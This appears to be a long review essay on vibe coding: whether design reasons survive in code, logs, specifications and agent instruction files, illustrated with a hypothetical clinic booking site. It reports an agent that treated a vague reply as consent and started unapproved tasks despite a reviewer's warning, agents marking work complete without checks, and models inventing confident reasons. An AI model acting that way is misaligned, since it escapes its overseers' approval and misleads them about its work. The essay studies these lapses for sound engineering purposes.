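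Fawzy and colleagues describe builders who could create a product but could not diagnose its first serious fault, and who copied suggested fixes without understanding them. In the videos that Chou and colleagues watched, one person thought a project was a mobile app until it turned out to be a website.

Fawzy and colleagues collected accounts from 2025 or earlier. Agents have since become much better at fixing bugs, so fewer people probably give up at the first one. The evidence of benefit is no stronger than the evidence of harm, since both consist mainly of anecdotes and company figures. Nobody has followed a group of first-time builders to see how many still had a working application a year later.

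### When the agent does the maintenance

One student in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues asked why anyone should bother to learn these things if an AI can do the building. The question is fair, because in Cuadron and Gupta's tests Claude Opus 5.5 extended its own earlier code almost as reliably as code by human developers. Current agents can also read a whole project and explain it on request, so a builder who has forgotten what a function does can find out in seconds. If agents will do all the later work, it may matter little that a builder cannot recognise an extract of code.

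The experiments can't settle this, because participants had no coding agent in the final test. Oertel and colleagues' participants searched for errors without any help, and Balepur and colleagues' students extended their games with a chatbot that refused to write the code for them. In a more relevant experiment, builders would return after some months to change their applications with an agent's help, and researchers would measure whether those who understood more got better results.

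The recordings give some reason to think that inspecting the code helps builders direct an agent's repairs. The person who sent 31 error messages had an agent the whole time but could not tell it anything new, and the suggestion to add delays pointed it towards a poor repair. Builders who had inspected the code could name the faulty component. Stronger agents need less of this help with bugs, but they still depend on someone noticing that a result is wrong. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, undetected mistakes made later requests fail more often.

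Builders also can't rely on an outside agent to hold the only understanding of a program. Lyu and colleagues report that when a provider updates its model, an agent built on it can start to plan and act differently even though the agent's developers have changed nothing. The next session on the clinic's site may therefore use a different model that works differently with the same files.

The owner probably needs to understand what the site does and why, rather than its code. She can safely forget, or never learn, how the site draws its calendar. But if she knows that it sends patients' notes to every member of staff, she can object. She also needs to remember that the 15-minute hold exists because of slow payments. The experiments tested how well people knew the text and logic of their programs, which an agent can look up at any time. They did not test whether builders knew why their programs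 were designed that way.

Asking the agent for those reasons is a risky substitute. One writer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that an AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason", which the writer considers worse than admitting it doesn't know. The owner could catch a false explanation of the 15 minutes if she remembered the slow payments. If she never knew about them, she couldn't tell it from a true one.

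## Can the reasons be recovered afterwards?

When the reasons for a design aren't written down, an agent asked to explain it later may give a plausible reason that isn't the original one. Suppose the clinic's site reminds patients of their appointments by text message. The owner pays for every message, so after a year she asks an agent why the site doesn't use email. The agent answers that people read texts sooner, which is true, and offers to switch. But in the first session, the agent chose texts because the owner had mentioned that half the email addresses from her old system no longer worked. She has since forgotten this, and the agent she asks now has no record of it. After the switch, many patients get no reminder.

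Explaining a program can mean saying what the code does, what the alternatives were, or why someone chose this design over them. Which of these a reader can recover depends on the sources available.

| Source | What does the program do? | What else could it have done? | Why this choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes | Only what the reader can think of | Only if a comment gives the reason |
| Tests | Yes, for the cases they cover | No | Only if a test checks the fact behind the choice |
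| Version history | What changed and when | Sometimes | Usually the aim, less often the need behind it |
| Chat log | What the user requested and the agent did | If they discussed it | If one of them stated it |
| A model's later explanation | Usually right | A long list | A guess, unless the model finds a written reason |

A reviewer can check a claim about behaviour by running the program, and can judge an alternative by trying it, but can only check a claim about why someone chose texts a year ago with evidence from that time.

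### What the code and its history preserve

Models are fairly reliable on the first question. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examines the history of a 21,000-line tool that Claude wrote over 25 sessions and 678 user instructions. Two models checked Claude's statements against the code, the test results and later events. By one model's count, 94.3% of Claude's statements of single facts and 91.1% of its explanations of how existing code worked were accurate. A person checked 400 of the verdicts and rarely disagreed.

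Most replies contained several statements, so between a fifth and a quarter of replies included at least one error. In one, Claude said four functions ran "millions of times", 33 seconds after working out that the busiest had run 296,681 times. These error rates come from a single project and concern claims that could be checked against the project's files. They do not measure how well a model can say why someone made a choice.

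*The Code of Theseus* (2026) has models recover the intent, requirements and architecture of more than 10,000 existing projects from their code. It then tests whether agents can rebuild software from the recovered documents, and concludes that the documents convey the design despite their flaws. A successful rebuild is good evidence that a document describes the design correctly, but not that it gives the original intent. An agent would build the same reminders from a document saying that the clinic uses texts because people read them sooner as from one that mentions the dead email addresses.

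A project's history sometimes records reasons that the code does not. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) searched commit messages, bug reports, review discussions and code comments for the reasons behind 63 changes made by 2021 to five popular Java projects. They found the goal of the change in 61 cases, the need behind it in 34, rejected alternatives in nine and constraints in none.

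One commit message, for example, recorded that the project was dropping a feature for negotiating network connections but gave no reason. The reason was in two bug reports, which described how the feature could crash on Android. One report also included the workarounds developers had considered.

People therefore leave many reasons unwritten too, so comparing vibe coding with a complete record would be unfair. Sun and colleagues also left out mailing lists and chat channels, which may have contained more of the reasons. But the projects they studied had several contributors, who had to explain themselves to one another in public. The clinic's owner discusses her site only with the agent, so her chat log may be the only record of a reason.

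### Linking decisions that someone wrote down

A written decision often depends on an earlier one that it does not mention. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026) tested whether models can find these unmentioned dependencies. The paper calls an earlier decision a premise of a later one if reversing it would force a review of the later one. A premise is stated if the later record refers to it and implicit if it does not.

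The main example comes from a British government publishing tool. In the ninth decision record, the team decided that the application would save every revision of a document in its own database. That makes sense only because the team had already decided, in the second record, to give the application a local data store, but the ninth record doesn't cite the second. If the team reversed the second decision, someone would have to remember to check the ninth.

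The researchers collected 1,060 decision records from 36 public projects and chose 60 as targets. For each target, they gave a model the record, with references to other records' numbers masked, and a list of up to 40 earlier records from the same project. The model had to pick out which earlier records were premises of the target. Two Claude models had already labelled all 1,529 possible pairs of target and earlier record. They agreed on 61 premises. Both classed 42 of these as stated and 16 as implicit, and they disagreed on how to class the other three.

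The study compared seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, with two simple methods. One of these methods counted how many words of an earlier record's title appeared in the target. For the results below, the models received titles and short extracts from the earlier records.

| System | Answers that were correct | Stated premises found | Implicit premises found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
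| Word overlap | 49% | 57% | 13% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68% | 93% | 67% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 62% | 95% | 94% | 0.75 |
| Gemma4-26B with reasoning | 78% | 85% | 67% | 0.80 |
| GLM-5.3 with reasoning | 74% | 86% | 90% | 0.80 |

The better models did more than match words. Eleven premises had titles that shared few words with the target. Matching by word overlap found none of them, while Qwen found about eight, or ten when it reasoned before answering. Small models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B found 75% of the implicit premises from the same material, but only 9% of its answers were correct.

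Implicit premises were still harder to find than stated ones for nearly every system. Reasoning helped Qwen find more of the implicit ones, partly because Qwen made more guesses when it reasoned. When Sandulu and colleagues let the word-overlap method make as many guesses as Qwen, its gain was 69% as large. Most of Qwen's distinct wrong answers were records on the same topic as the target, but the target did not depend on them.

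The percentages in that column are rough because there are only 16 implicit premises. The labels are also somewhat unstable. When the researchers removed one worked example from the labelling instructions, the two Claude models agreed again on only 12 of the 16.

A more basic limit is that every correct answer was already in the list. If the clinic had one record about importing patients from the old system and another about sending texts, a model could probably connect them, but if the owner's remark about dead addresses had never left the chat, the model would have no record of it to connect. The study also did not ask the projects' developers for their reasons, so it shows that models can find logical dependencies between decisions, which is useful, but not that they can recover motives.

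Missed links may also do little harm in projects that keep good records. Among 66 reversed decisions, the researchers found only two or three cases where a later decision still in force depended on the reversed one. They searched for unmentioned links in just 30 of the 66, so they may have missed some.

### Good arguments and actual reasons

*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025; published in ACM TOSEM in 2026) is the study closest to asking a model why a design decision was made. The researchers gave each of five models 100 architectural problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub, along with the decisions people had made, and asked for the reasons. They then compared the models' arguments with those the human experts had given.

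The models found between 63% and 72% of the experts' arguments, depending on how the researchers prompted them. The models gave about five arguments per decision and the experts about two, so only 24% to 28% of the models' arguments matched an expert's. The researchers judged most of the rest correct and helpful, and judged only 2% to 3% of all the models' arguments misleading.

The additional arguments can help an architect who is still deciding, since they may include a good point that the experts overlooked. But they are a problem for someone trying to find out why a past decision was made, because a list of five sound arguments doesn't show which two influenced it.

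In one case, a team had chosen the operating system Debian partly because they had already lost time moving to it from other versions of Linux. The models could list Debian's general advantages, but Zhou and colleagues found that the models typically lacked this kind of practical experience. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would surely produce better arguments. They still couldn't include the team's lost time unless someone supplied that information.

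The clinic's agent is in the same position when it has to explain an old choice in a new session. Without the owner's remark, it can only offer a reason that fits the code, such as "the owner asked for texts" or "the tutorial used texts".

Asking the agent right after it makes a choice is better, because the facts are still in its context. Even then, the model generates its explanation after the choice, so the reason it gives may not be the one that led to the choice. None of the studies here tested how often the stated reason matches the actual one.

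Sometimes there was no reason beyond a default. Ong and Vikati's tests showed that an agent's choice of login system depends largely on the project's framework. Asked to justify the choice, an agent could list real advantages, but it would probably have chosen the same system for a different kind of business. The accurate record would be "This is the usual choice for this framework, and nobody compared it with anything else." With that record, the next agent would know it could change the choice without breaking an unwritten requirement, as with the booking slot whose length came from a tutorial.

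A reviewer can partly test a claimed reason by experiment. In the clinic's case, the reviewer could give the agent the original request ten times with the remark about dead addresses and ten times without it. If the agent chose text messages nine times in each set, the remark probably made little difference. If it chose them only when it had read the remark, the remark probably mattered. This would show what the model tends to do, not what happened in one session. The experiment also requires the original model, project files and conversation.

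### The chat log as evidence

Some builders no longer have that conversation. Leith lost some of the transcripts because he learned too late that the coding tool deletes them after 30 days by default. Other people keep theirs deliberately. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found 14,789 sessions in 1,441 public projects whose developers used SpecStory, a tool that saves agent conversations as text files alongside the code.

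*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 more sessions from developers who had installed Entire, a tool that records each session and links it to the resulting commits. GitHub also shows the logs of its own cloud agent for public projects, so *AgentLogs* (2026) could gather 635,886 of those sessions without needing developers to opt in.

Many logs exist, but these collections can't show what share of builders keep one, because they contain only logs that survived. They also come from people who publish code on GitHub, which the clinic's owner probably doesn't do.

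The length of session logs also makes the reasons hard to recover. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected average about 13 user prompts and more than 100 tool calls, and the GitHub sessions average about 119 log entries. In *Soei* (2026), which proposes a more compact record, 19 of 45 sessions lasted more than 24 hours. A tool with a limited reading window would replay only about the first two mebibytes and miss nearly half of the data.

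A model can search a long log, but somebody has to know what to look for. In one instruction from Leith's project, the user reminded Claude that they had already "talked at length" about a naming question and settled it, and asked it to find the conversation. That user remembered making a decision, but the clinic's owner had forgotten hers, so she had no reason to ask an agent to look for it.

Summaries are shorter but can drop the important part. At Idaho National Laboratory, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) tried out rules for AI-assisted work on a program that simulates tritium in fusion reactors. The rules, described in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, follow an industry quality standard for nuclear facilities. They require developers to link each change to a note on its intent and design rationale, and to store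 the session log with the code.

Bhave and colleagues found that AI-written summaries of agent logs "abbreviated or obscured" how the agent had made its decisions. Agents also overlooked written instructions during long sessions. The researchers therefore recommend using a script to save the full log automatically with every commit, and compressing only older logs.

Keeping full chat logs risks exposing private information. *Soei* found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the 45 sessions. If the clinic's owner pasted a patient's complaint into the chat to explain a bug, the log would also contain health data, and storing the log in a public project would publish that data.

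New tools are meant to link each piece of code to the conversation that produced it. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for recording which model produced a piece of code and in which conversation. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) placed the format in the consultancy's "Assess" category in April 2026 and reported early interest from teams. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a statement for each commit that identifies its session logs by a digital fingerprint, so that a reviewer could tell if someone had altered a log. Its examples are illustrations, not records from real use.

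With tools like these, a reviewer could start at the line of code that sends a text message and find the chat in which the owner mentioned the dead addresses.

### Is prompt-built code reproducible and auditable?

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, by Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), makes the stronger claim that vibe coding is not reproducible, because the same prompt in the same context can produce different code, and a team without a stable specification can answer "why is this code here?" only by reconstructing a conversation that people rarely preserve. The paper also argues that vibe coding is not auditable, because the reasoning is in a temporary chat log and a reviewer has only the code to judge. Díaz and colleagues present their conceptual analysis, which relies mainly on practitioners' reports, as a first step rather than a validated theory.

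An agent may not produce the same code twice from the same prompt, but this matters less than it seems, because version control keeps an exact copy of last year's program to run or inspect. Two human programmers would also write different code from the same request, and so might two runs of an agent from the same specification. The specification does, however, provide a fixed standard for judging both results.

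Barba (2026), in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, defends this narrower standard for scientific software. She accepts that nobody can repeat the process that generated the code, and asks that the code itself be readable, tested and accounted for. One of her main tools is the characterization test, which records what a trusted function does now and fails if a later change alters that behavior. She thinks transcripts are mostly dead ends and not worth keeping as the record, and that the important history belongs in tests, commit messages and decision records that someone maintains.

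Barba's standard requires a researcher to confirm that the recorded behaviour is the intended one, because a characterization test of code that nobody has read preserves wrong guesses as well as right ones. If the clinic's site sends reminders at three in the morning, an agent can write a test that passes only if it keeps doing so. The owner could check the time of a text message, but not how the site stores passwords.

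The claim about auditing is too broad, since hundreds of thousands of session logs are open to inspection. An auditor can also learn things from a log that can't be learned from the finished program. In *Soei*'s data, agents marked 322 items on their to-do lists as complete after editing code, and in 186 of those cases there was no test or other check in between.

Díaz and colleagues are right about a builder who keeps only the code. More generally, prompt-built software is as auditable as the records its builder keeps. With the full log, an auditor can establish whether the owner ever approved letting all staff read patients' notes. The auditor still can't be sure whether the agent's stated reason for suggesting it was the real one.

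### What architects would let AI write

Professional software architects already use AI to write such records. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at a conference in July 2026. Of the 18 who described their background, 12 were academics and six worked in industry. The participants were volunteers with a median of five years' experience in architecture, so the results are informed opinion rather than a survey of the profession.

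Several participants said that drafting decision records was one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI. They also used it to describe a system's structure, propose alternatives, compare trade-offs, look for security threats and reconstruct documentation for old systems. One pointed out that decision records now help agents too, because agents otherwise don't retain the design between sessions.

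The group wanted people to keep making the architectural decisions, to stay accountable for them, and to write the rules that agents must follow. One participant's organisation has a rules document that "only humans can touch", because it has to be short and precise and it governs both staff and agents. Another, speaking as a lawyer, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish". The participants did not settle whether one person could really answer for a very large system that AI manages.

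They wanted more checking when a mistake could do more harm. One would accept work without fully understanding it if the possible damage was limited, and another grew more cautious as a system came closer to having real users.

This division of labour works only if the person supplies or corrects the reason in the draft. Van Heesch and colleagues warn of "fly-by approval", in which people confirm an agent's frequent requests out of habit, as they do with cookie banners. A decision record approved that way is only a model's later explanation in a more official format. If the clinic's agent drafts "We use texts because people read them sooner" and the owner clicks yes out of habit, the next agent will find a misleading reason that has a date and the owner's approval.

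One participant observed that vibe coders go straight from rough requirements to a program, so whoever built the harness designed the architecture. If so, the company that chose the tool's defaults has some of the missing reasons. Those reasons would explain why a database suits the company's typical customer, but the clinic's owner would still have to find out whether her clinic is typical.

### A legal duty to justify the design

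The law requires makers of some software to keep design documentation. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Article 10(4) requires manufacturers to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under Annex II, section 4, the documentation must justify the solutions they adopted to meet the safety and performance requirements and include evidence that those solutions work. Manufacturers must keep it available for at least ten years after the last device goes on the market (Article 10(8)).

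This rule doesn't cover a booking site, but it would probably cover an app that chooses exercises to treat a patient's injured back, even if the same physiotherapist built it with the same agent in an afternoon.

The rule requires reasons only for technical choices that affect safety and performance. If a limit on the number of exercises is medically sound, an expert could in principle justify it afterwards, even without knowing what led the agent to choose it. But section 3 of the same annex also requires information that makes the design stages understandable, and a manufacturer who had kept only the finished code would struggle to provide that.

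## Trials of specifications and instruction files

A later agent can only guess at a reason that nobody recorded, so the obvious remedy is to write things down before or during the work. People who build with agents mostly do this in specifications and in instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which tell agents things like where files belong and which libraries to avoid.

Specifications and instruction files take time and money to produce, so they are worth having only if they lead to better software or safer changes. Who writes them also matters. If an agent expands a one-sentence prompt into a ten-page specification and nobody corrects it, the specification contains the same guesses that the agent would otherwise have put straight into the code.

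### From a request to code

In spec-driven development, people and agents write a specification first, and an agent then builds from it. Amazon's Kiro, GitHub's Spec Kit and Fission AI's OpenSpec are tools for this. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in about 85,000 public GitHub projects in July 2026, although one app generator had created nearly 14,000 of those projects.

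OpenSpec was the most common tool in the 266 active, popular projects that they studied closely. A change to the clinic's booking site might go through it like this:

1. The owner types, "Charge patients who cancel late."
2. The agent drafts a specification of the change. It contains a requirement, "A patient who cancels less than 24 hours before an appointment MUST pay the full price", and a scenario in which a patient cancels 23 hours before and the site charges the full price.
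3. The owner reviews the draft. The 24 hours and the full price were both guesses, and she changes the charge to half the price.
4. The agent writes its technical plan in a separate file, including how the site will charge a card after the booking.
5. It divides the plan into tasks, such as changing the cancellation page and testing the charge.
6. It writes the code and runs a verification command, which checks the result against the specification.
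7. OpenSpec merges the new rule into the site's lasting specification of cancellations and moves the record of the change to an archive.

The code and the specification can still disagree. If the specification sets a limit of 24 hours and the agent programs 12, Agarwal and colleagues call this implementation drift. If the owner later asks for 12 hours in a chat and nobody updates the specification, it goes out of date, which they call spec decay. An automatic check can reveal the disagreement in both cases, but a person has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong. OpenSpec's verification command checks for drift when a change is finished. To detect later decay, people built their own checks, and one such command worked only about half the time.

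### Building with and without a specification

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of writing a specification first. It used 200 existing command-line programs. An agent received a program's manual and a working copy that it could run but not inspect, and had to write a new program that behaved the same way. In the ordinary condition, one agent explored the original and wrote the code as it went along. In the other, one agent explored the original and wrote a specification, which a second agent used to write the program.

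| Model | Hidden tests passed without a specification | Hidden tests passed with one | Average cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | $2.54 without, $5.85 with |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | $2.56 without, $3.79 with |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | $0.35 without, $0.53 with |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | $2.03 without, $3.17 with |

The gains of about 3 to 7 percentage points are modest but statistically significant for every model. With GPT-5.5, the specification led to a better program in 150 cases and a worse one in 38. It also raised the share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests from 5.5% to 16.5%.

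One case shows how a specification can help even when it adds no new information. The original program fills in text templates and has a large library of functions. An agent working without a specification displayed the complete list of function groups early on, but never mentioned six of them again. It left those six out of its program, which caused 126 tests to fail. In the condition with a specification, an agent had recorded the functions in a file that the programming agent could consult throughout.

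The comparison is not entirely fair, because the version with a specification cost 48% to 130% more. Chen and colleagues argue that extra resources would not have helped the ordinary agents, which all stopped on their own long before their limit of 1,000 steps. The step limit therefore doesn't explain the difference, but any second look at the program might have helped, whether or not it produced a document. A stricter test would have made the ordinary agent spend the same amount as the version with a specification, using the extra money for more exploration and revision.

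Writing the specification also did not ensure that the code followed it. In 26 of 50 sampled test failures, the specification was correct but the code departed from it. In another 20, the specification was missing the relevant behaviour, too vague or wrong. The specification's format made little difference. On 50 programs, GPT-5.4-mini passed 55.9% of tests without a specification. With one, it passed between 60.7% and 62.6%, depending on whether the exploring agent chose its own structure, used OpenSpec's format or filled in six standard headings.

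The main limitation for the clinic is that nobody in this experiment had to find out what a person wanted. Running the working program could settle any question about its behaviour, whereas only the owner knows the rule about patients' notes. SpecFirst measures the benefit of collecting available facts in one place. Supplying facts that the agent lacks can help far more, as when complete requirements raised one model's pass rate in SWE-Clar from 6% to 75%.

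### Telling the agent how to structure the program

A specification of behaviour does not determine the architecture. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) tested written architectural guidance on a small task-management system. The guidance divided the system into seven parts and required its services to communicate through a shared message channel instead of calling one another directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built the system three times with a prose description of this architecture and three times from a list of features alone. A language model scored the results out of 10.

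| Score | Features only | With architecture guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the architecture | 3.00 | 7.67 |
| Obeys the stated constraints | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Completeness | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| Code quality | 7.33 | 9.00 |
| Average | 5.08 | 8.42 |

The average rose by 3.34 points, but 2.42 of those came from the top two rows, which measure agreement with an architecture that the features-only agent had never seen. Canedo's definition of completeness also counts the parts named in the guidance. Code quality is the only score whose definition doesn't depend on the guidance, and it contributed about 0.4 points to the rise. All the systems had code for every requested function. None of the systems built without guidance used a message channel, which is unsurprising because nobody had asked for one.

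With only three attempts in each condition, this is weak evidence that guidance improves software in general. It is better evidence that an agent will follow a structure it is given but won't invent that structure by itself. The finding is useful to a builder who already knows which architecture the project needs, but the clinic's owner doesn't know this.

Canedo's main experiment compared five ways of writing the same guidance, using six models and three attempts per combination. Format made little difference with Sonnet 4.6, whose average scores varied by only 0.17 points. It made more difference with weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash programmed a third of the required web addresses when the guidance was written in prose, and all of them when it was written as empty function definitions to fill in. All six models are now old, so a builder with a current one can probably write ordinary prose.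 Every format also included the reasons for the design, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons helped.

Adding constraints can also make a task harder. Canedo cites an experiment by Dente and colleagues in which adding architectural constraints to a fixed description of a program's interface lowered performance by an average of 30 percentage points. Each constraint gives an agent another way to fail, so a builder should include only those that someone needs.

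### Instruction files and the quality of code

In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied real projects instead of set tasks. They applied difference-in-differences to 518 open-source projects that had started using coding agents, and grouped them by whether they contained instruction files, agent settings or similar documents.

The clearest results come from projects that had not previously used AI tools built into a code editor. After these projects adopted agents, code complexity rose by 53% in those without such documents and by 27% in those with some. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 24% and 14%, respectively. Both groups wrote code faster, and the projects with documents added slightly more of it.

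Under the usual assumptions, this design can estimate how agents affected each group, but it can't show that the documents caused the difference between the groups, because nobody assigned the documents at random. Timing is a particular problem, because Denisov-Blanch and colleagues sorted the projects by the files present in November 2025, at the end of the study period. Among the projects behind the main result, only 3.8% of those with documents had added one before the month they adopted agents, and a document can't have improved code written before it was added.

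Teams that write instruction files may also review code more carefully or use better models, which would make the files look more useful than they are. Some teams may have written theirs because the code was already deteriorating, which would have the opposite effect. The difference between the two complexity estimates is also uncertain. Their standard errors give a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference if the estimates are treated as independent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could take a set of new projects and give half of them an instruction file before any agent starts work.

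Controlled experiments on instruction files have given mixed results. According to the summary in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026), one found that AGENTS.md files reduced agents' running time and output, while others found higher costs and little or no gain in completed tasks. In another, the most helpful instructions were prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code".

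Even useful instructions often lack a reason. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular GitHub projects in which 74% of the instructions to agents gave no reason. An instruction such as "Hold each slot for 15 minutes" would stop an agent from changing the clinic's hold time by accident, but the owner could not tell from it whether to shorten the hold once the bank speeds up its payments.

### Rules that the code already breaks

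An error in an instruction file can affect every later session. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about file and folder locations in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects against the code, and estimate that only 2.2% were wrong. When a file or folder disappeared, people corrected 61% of the outdated statements, usually in the same commit that changed the code. The other 39% were still wrong when the study ended, and had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

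Rules about architecture were less accurate. The researchers found 184 rules that a program could check, such as a ban on importing one part of the project into another. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those 33 remained broken. One file barred agents from using a certain library in business code, which already imported it 107 times. The true share of broken rules is probably higher, because the automatic checker had missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that seemed to hold.

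Many of the broken rules describe a goal, such as moving away from an old library. Such goals are worth writing down, but few of the files include a note that the work is unfinished. If the clinic's file states that only the server may read patients' notes, but an older page still reads them directly, an agent will find code that contradicts its instructions. The file should list the old page as an exception that somebody still has to fix.

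Agents tend to follow an instruction file even when the code contradicts it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu with 320 agent runs. Without a corrective instruction, the agents followed an outdated instruction file over the current code in 90.1% of their choices. An outdated rule can therefore do more harm than no rule, since an agent without one would probably have followed the current code.

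### What people write and whether they maintain it

Makers of specification tools mostly recommend that a specification describe what the software should do and that a separate document cover how to build it. Agarwal and colleagues found that users often ignore this advice. They interviewed 21 people who work with specifications, eight of whom had made specification tools, and used a language model to classify 1,000 specification documents from their sample of projects. By this estimate, 77.6% contained implementation details, and three-quarters of those named things like functions, file paths or library versions.

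Several users had good reason to include such details. They thought the agent would otherwise do the work badly, or it couldn't know about an internal service. But a document that names a function becomes wrong as soon as someone renames the function, even if patients notice no difference. A rule such as "Cancelling within 24 hours costs half the price" stays true until the clinic changes its policy.

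An estimated 82% of the documents described new features, and many people skipped the specification process for small changes and bug fixes. One said that for an urgent repair "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow". This saves effort, but small repairs also change behaviour, so if a clinic's specification covers only large features, its software will gradually acquire rules that the specification doesn't contain.

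After the agent has built a feature, some people update the specification as the software changes, others keep it as a historical record, and a few throw it away. In the GitHub sample, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. This doesn't prove neglect, because OpenSpec moves each completed change to a new location, which hides its earlier history, and historical records don't need revision. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare the specifications with the code, which would be necessary to find out how many are out of date.

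A full archive may also fail to preserve the reasons for a design. In most of the archived records, agents described what had changed but not why. The clinic could have a dated document for every feature and still have no record that half of its patients' email addresses did not work.

### When the agent writes the specification

In nearly all the interviews, an agent drafted the specification and the person supplied the intent and reviewed the result. Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, show how little a person can contribute when working this way. They studied 18 pairs of university students, most close to graduation, who had one week to build an application with coding agents and had to write a specification for each part before its code.

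Agents committed 69% of the 277 specifications. Students declared only 1% as handwritten, and the rest had no declared origin. In six projects, an agent committed every specification. One request to an agent read "you can write the spec". Another asked in 66 words for a specification of each part of a whole application. Other students gave detailed instructions, so a file committed by an agent may still contain a student's ideas.

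An agent can write a specification that has all the headings and testable conditions but does not describe the system the user wanted. The specifications from agents were longer, and 91% of them listed conditions that the finished software had to meet, compared with 73% of those without a declared origin. Yet only 33% of the students who answered a survey felt that the specification was truly theirs, and 48% agreed that it described the system they had wanted.

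The documents also had limited influence on the programs. Only 39% of the lines of code students added came from commits that pointed to an existing specification, and students edited only 12% of the specifications after work on the code began. One team had an agent write specifications near the deadline and rewrote the project's history so that the specifications seemed to predate the code.

The assignment encouraged some of this by requiring 100,000 lines of code. Only three teams reached that target, all with generated code that their applications never used. Professionals with a sensible deadline would probably behave better. Still, the study shows that a dated specification is poor evidence that a person made the decisions in it.

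Users can restore their intent by reviewing a draft specification, but only if they read the statements that depend on their wishes, understand them and correct the wrong ones. One tool maker interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues reads each draft asking "is that what I want?" Another participant found that forcing the agent to write a specification prompted a useful conversation about the goal. But most of the tool users in the study read specifications only in part or had another agent review them.

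An owner who reads only part of a draft specification can lose most of the benefit of checking it. In the earlier invented example, an agent gets one of the clinic's 20 decisions wrong on average. If the owner reads all 20 and recognises a wrong one four times out of five, an average of 0.2 errors remain. If she reads only five, chosen at random, 0.8 remain. A well-chosen five would help more, so the agent should put its own guesses about privacy, money and lost data first in the document, and the database later.

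The owner's review also depends on wording she can understand. She can correct "Every member of staff can read why a patient is coming", but she will probably approve "The staff role has read access to the appointments table" without realising that it means the same thing. The review then only adds text, and it may do harm because the next agent will treat the approved sentence as her decision.

In Abdo and Brom's workflow, another agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects before the user approves it. Review reports survive for four specifications, and the first review of each found at least one defect serious enough to block the work. Common defects were technical claims without evidence and conditions too subjective to test. Nobody checked whether these findings were correct. Even an accurate reviewer that flagged "cancel in good time" as vague couldn't know that the clinic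 means 24 hours.

Written approval rules are also weak if the agent they apply to is the one enforcing them. Abdo and Brom ran their workflow on nine pieces of their own work, including books as well as software. Its rules required the coordinating agent to stop whenever it found a change to a file that no task had declared. The agent recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped the work in only four cases. Most of the changes came from file-synchronisation software or from Abdo and Brom's own requests, so continuing was often harmless.

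In one case, the coordinating agent asked whether to keep the figures in a book chapter or replace them, received a vague reply, and took it as consent. It added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved them, but the coordinating agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes. The authors later ordered it to undo the replacement. The study has no comparison without controls such as the approved list and the reviewing agent, so it can't show how many mistakes they prevented. The case does show why an approval step should be part of the harness, where the model cannot skip it.

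### Is the specification the real program?

Monperrus makes the most ambitious claim for specifications, that people can maintain them instead of code. Monperrus bases this on the experiment in which agents built a coding agent from a 926-word specification, and argues that people should review the specification instead of the code.

A model also wrote the 926-word specification. This was less of a problem than it would be for the clinic, because coding agents are familiar programs and a model can describe a typical one without knowing anything about a particular user. Monperrus acknowledges that the specification is simple and that it is uncertain how well the method works with specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words. An error in the specification would appear in every program generated from it.

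He suggests finding gaps by giving the specification to two engineers or two models and comparing the resulting programs. If one program holds a slot for 5 minutes and the other for 15, the specification needs to state the time. Agreement is less informative, because models often share habits, as Zhu and colleagues found. Two models might both let all staff read patients' notes, and the comparison would not reveal the gap.

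Monperrus also advises treating any behaviour the specification omits as intentionally undefined. That suits an expert who has considered what to leave open, but the clinic's owner did not mean to leave her patients' privacy undefined.

The most favourable large example is an OpenAI project that Ryan Lopopolo described on the company's engineering blog in February 2026. As Monperrus summarises it, three to seven engineers used Codex to build a codebase of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. They kept a structured folder of documents alongside the code and treated them, not the code, as the reference for how the system should work.

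The project shows that a small professional team can direct agents through written documents on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence that the documents are the real program, because Monperrus calls the codebase regenerable but does not report that anyone rebuilt it from them. He also doesn't report who wrote the documents or how the team made the agents follow them. The case supports careful specification by experts if the engineers decided what went into the documents, but if agents wrote most of them, that support depends on how closely the engineers read the drafts.

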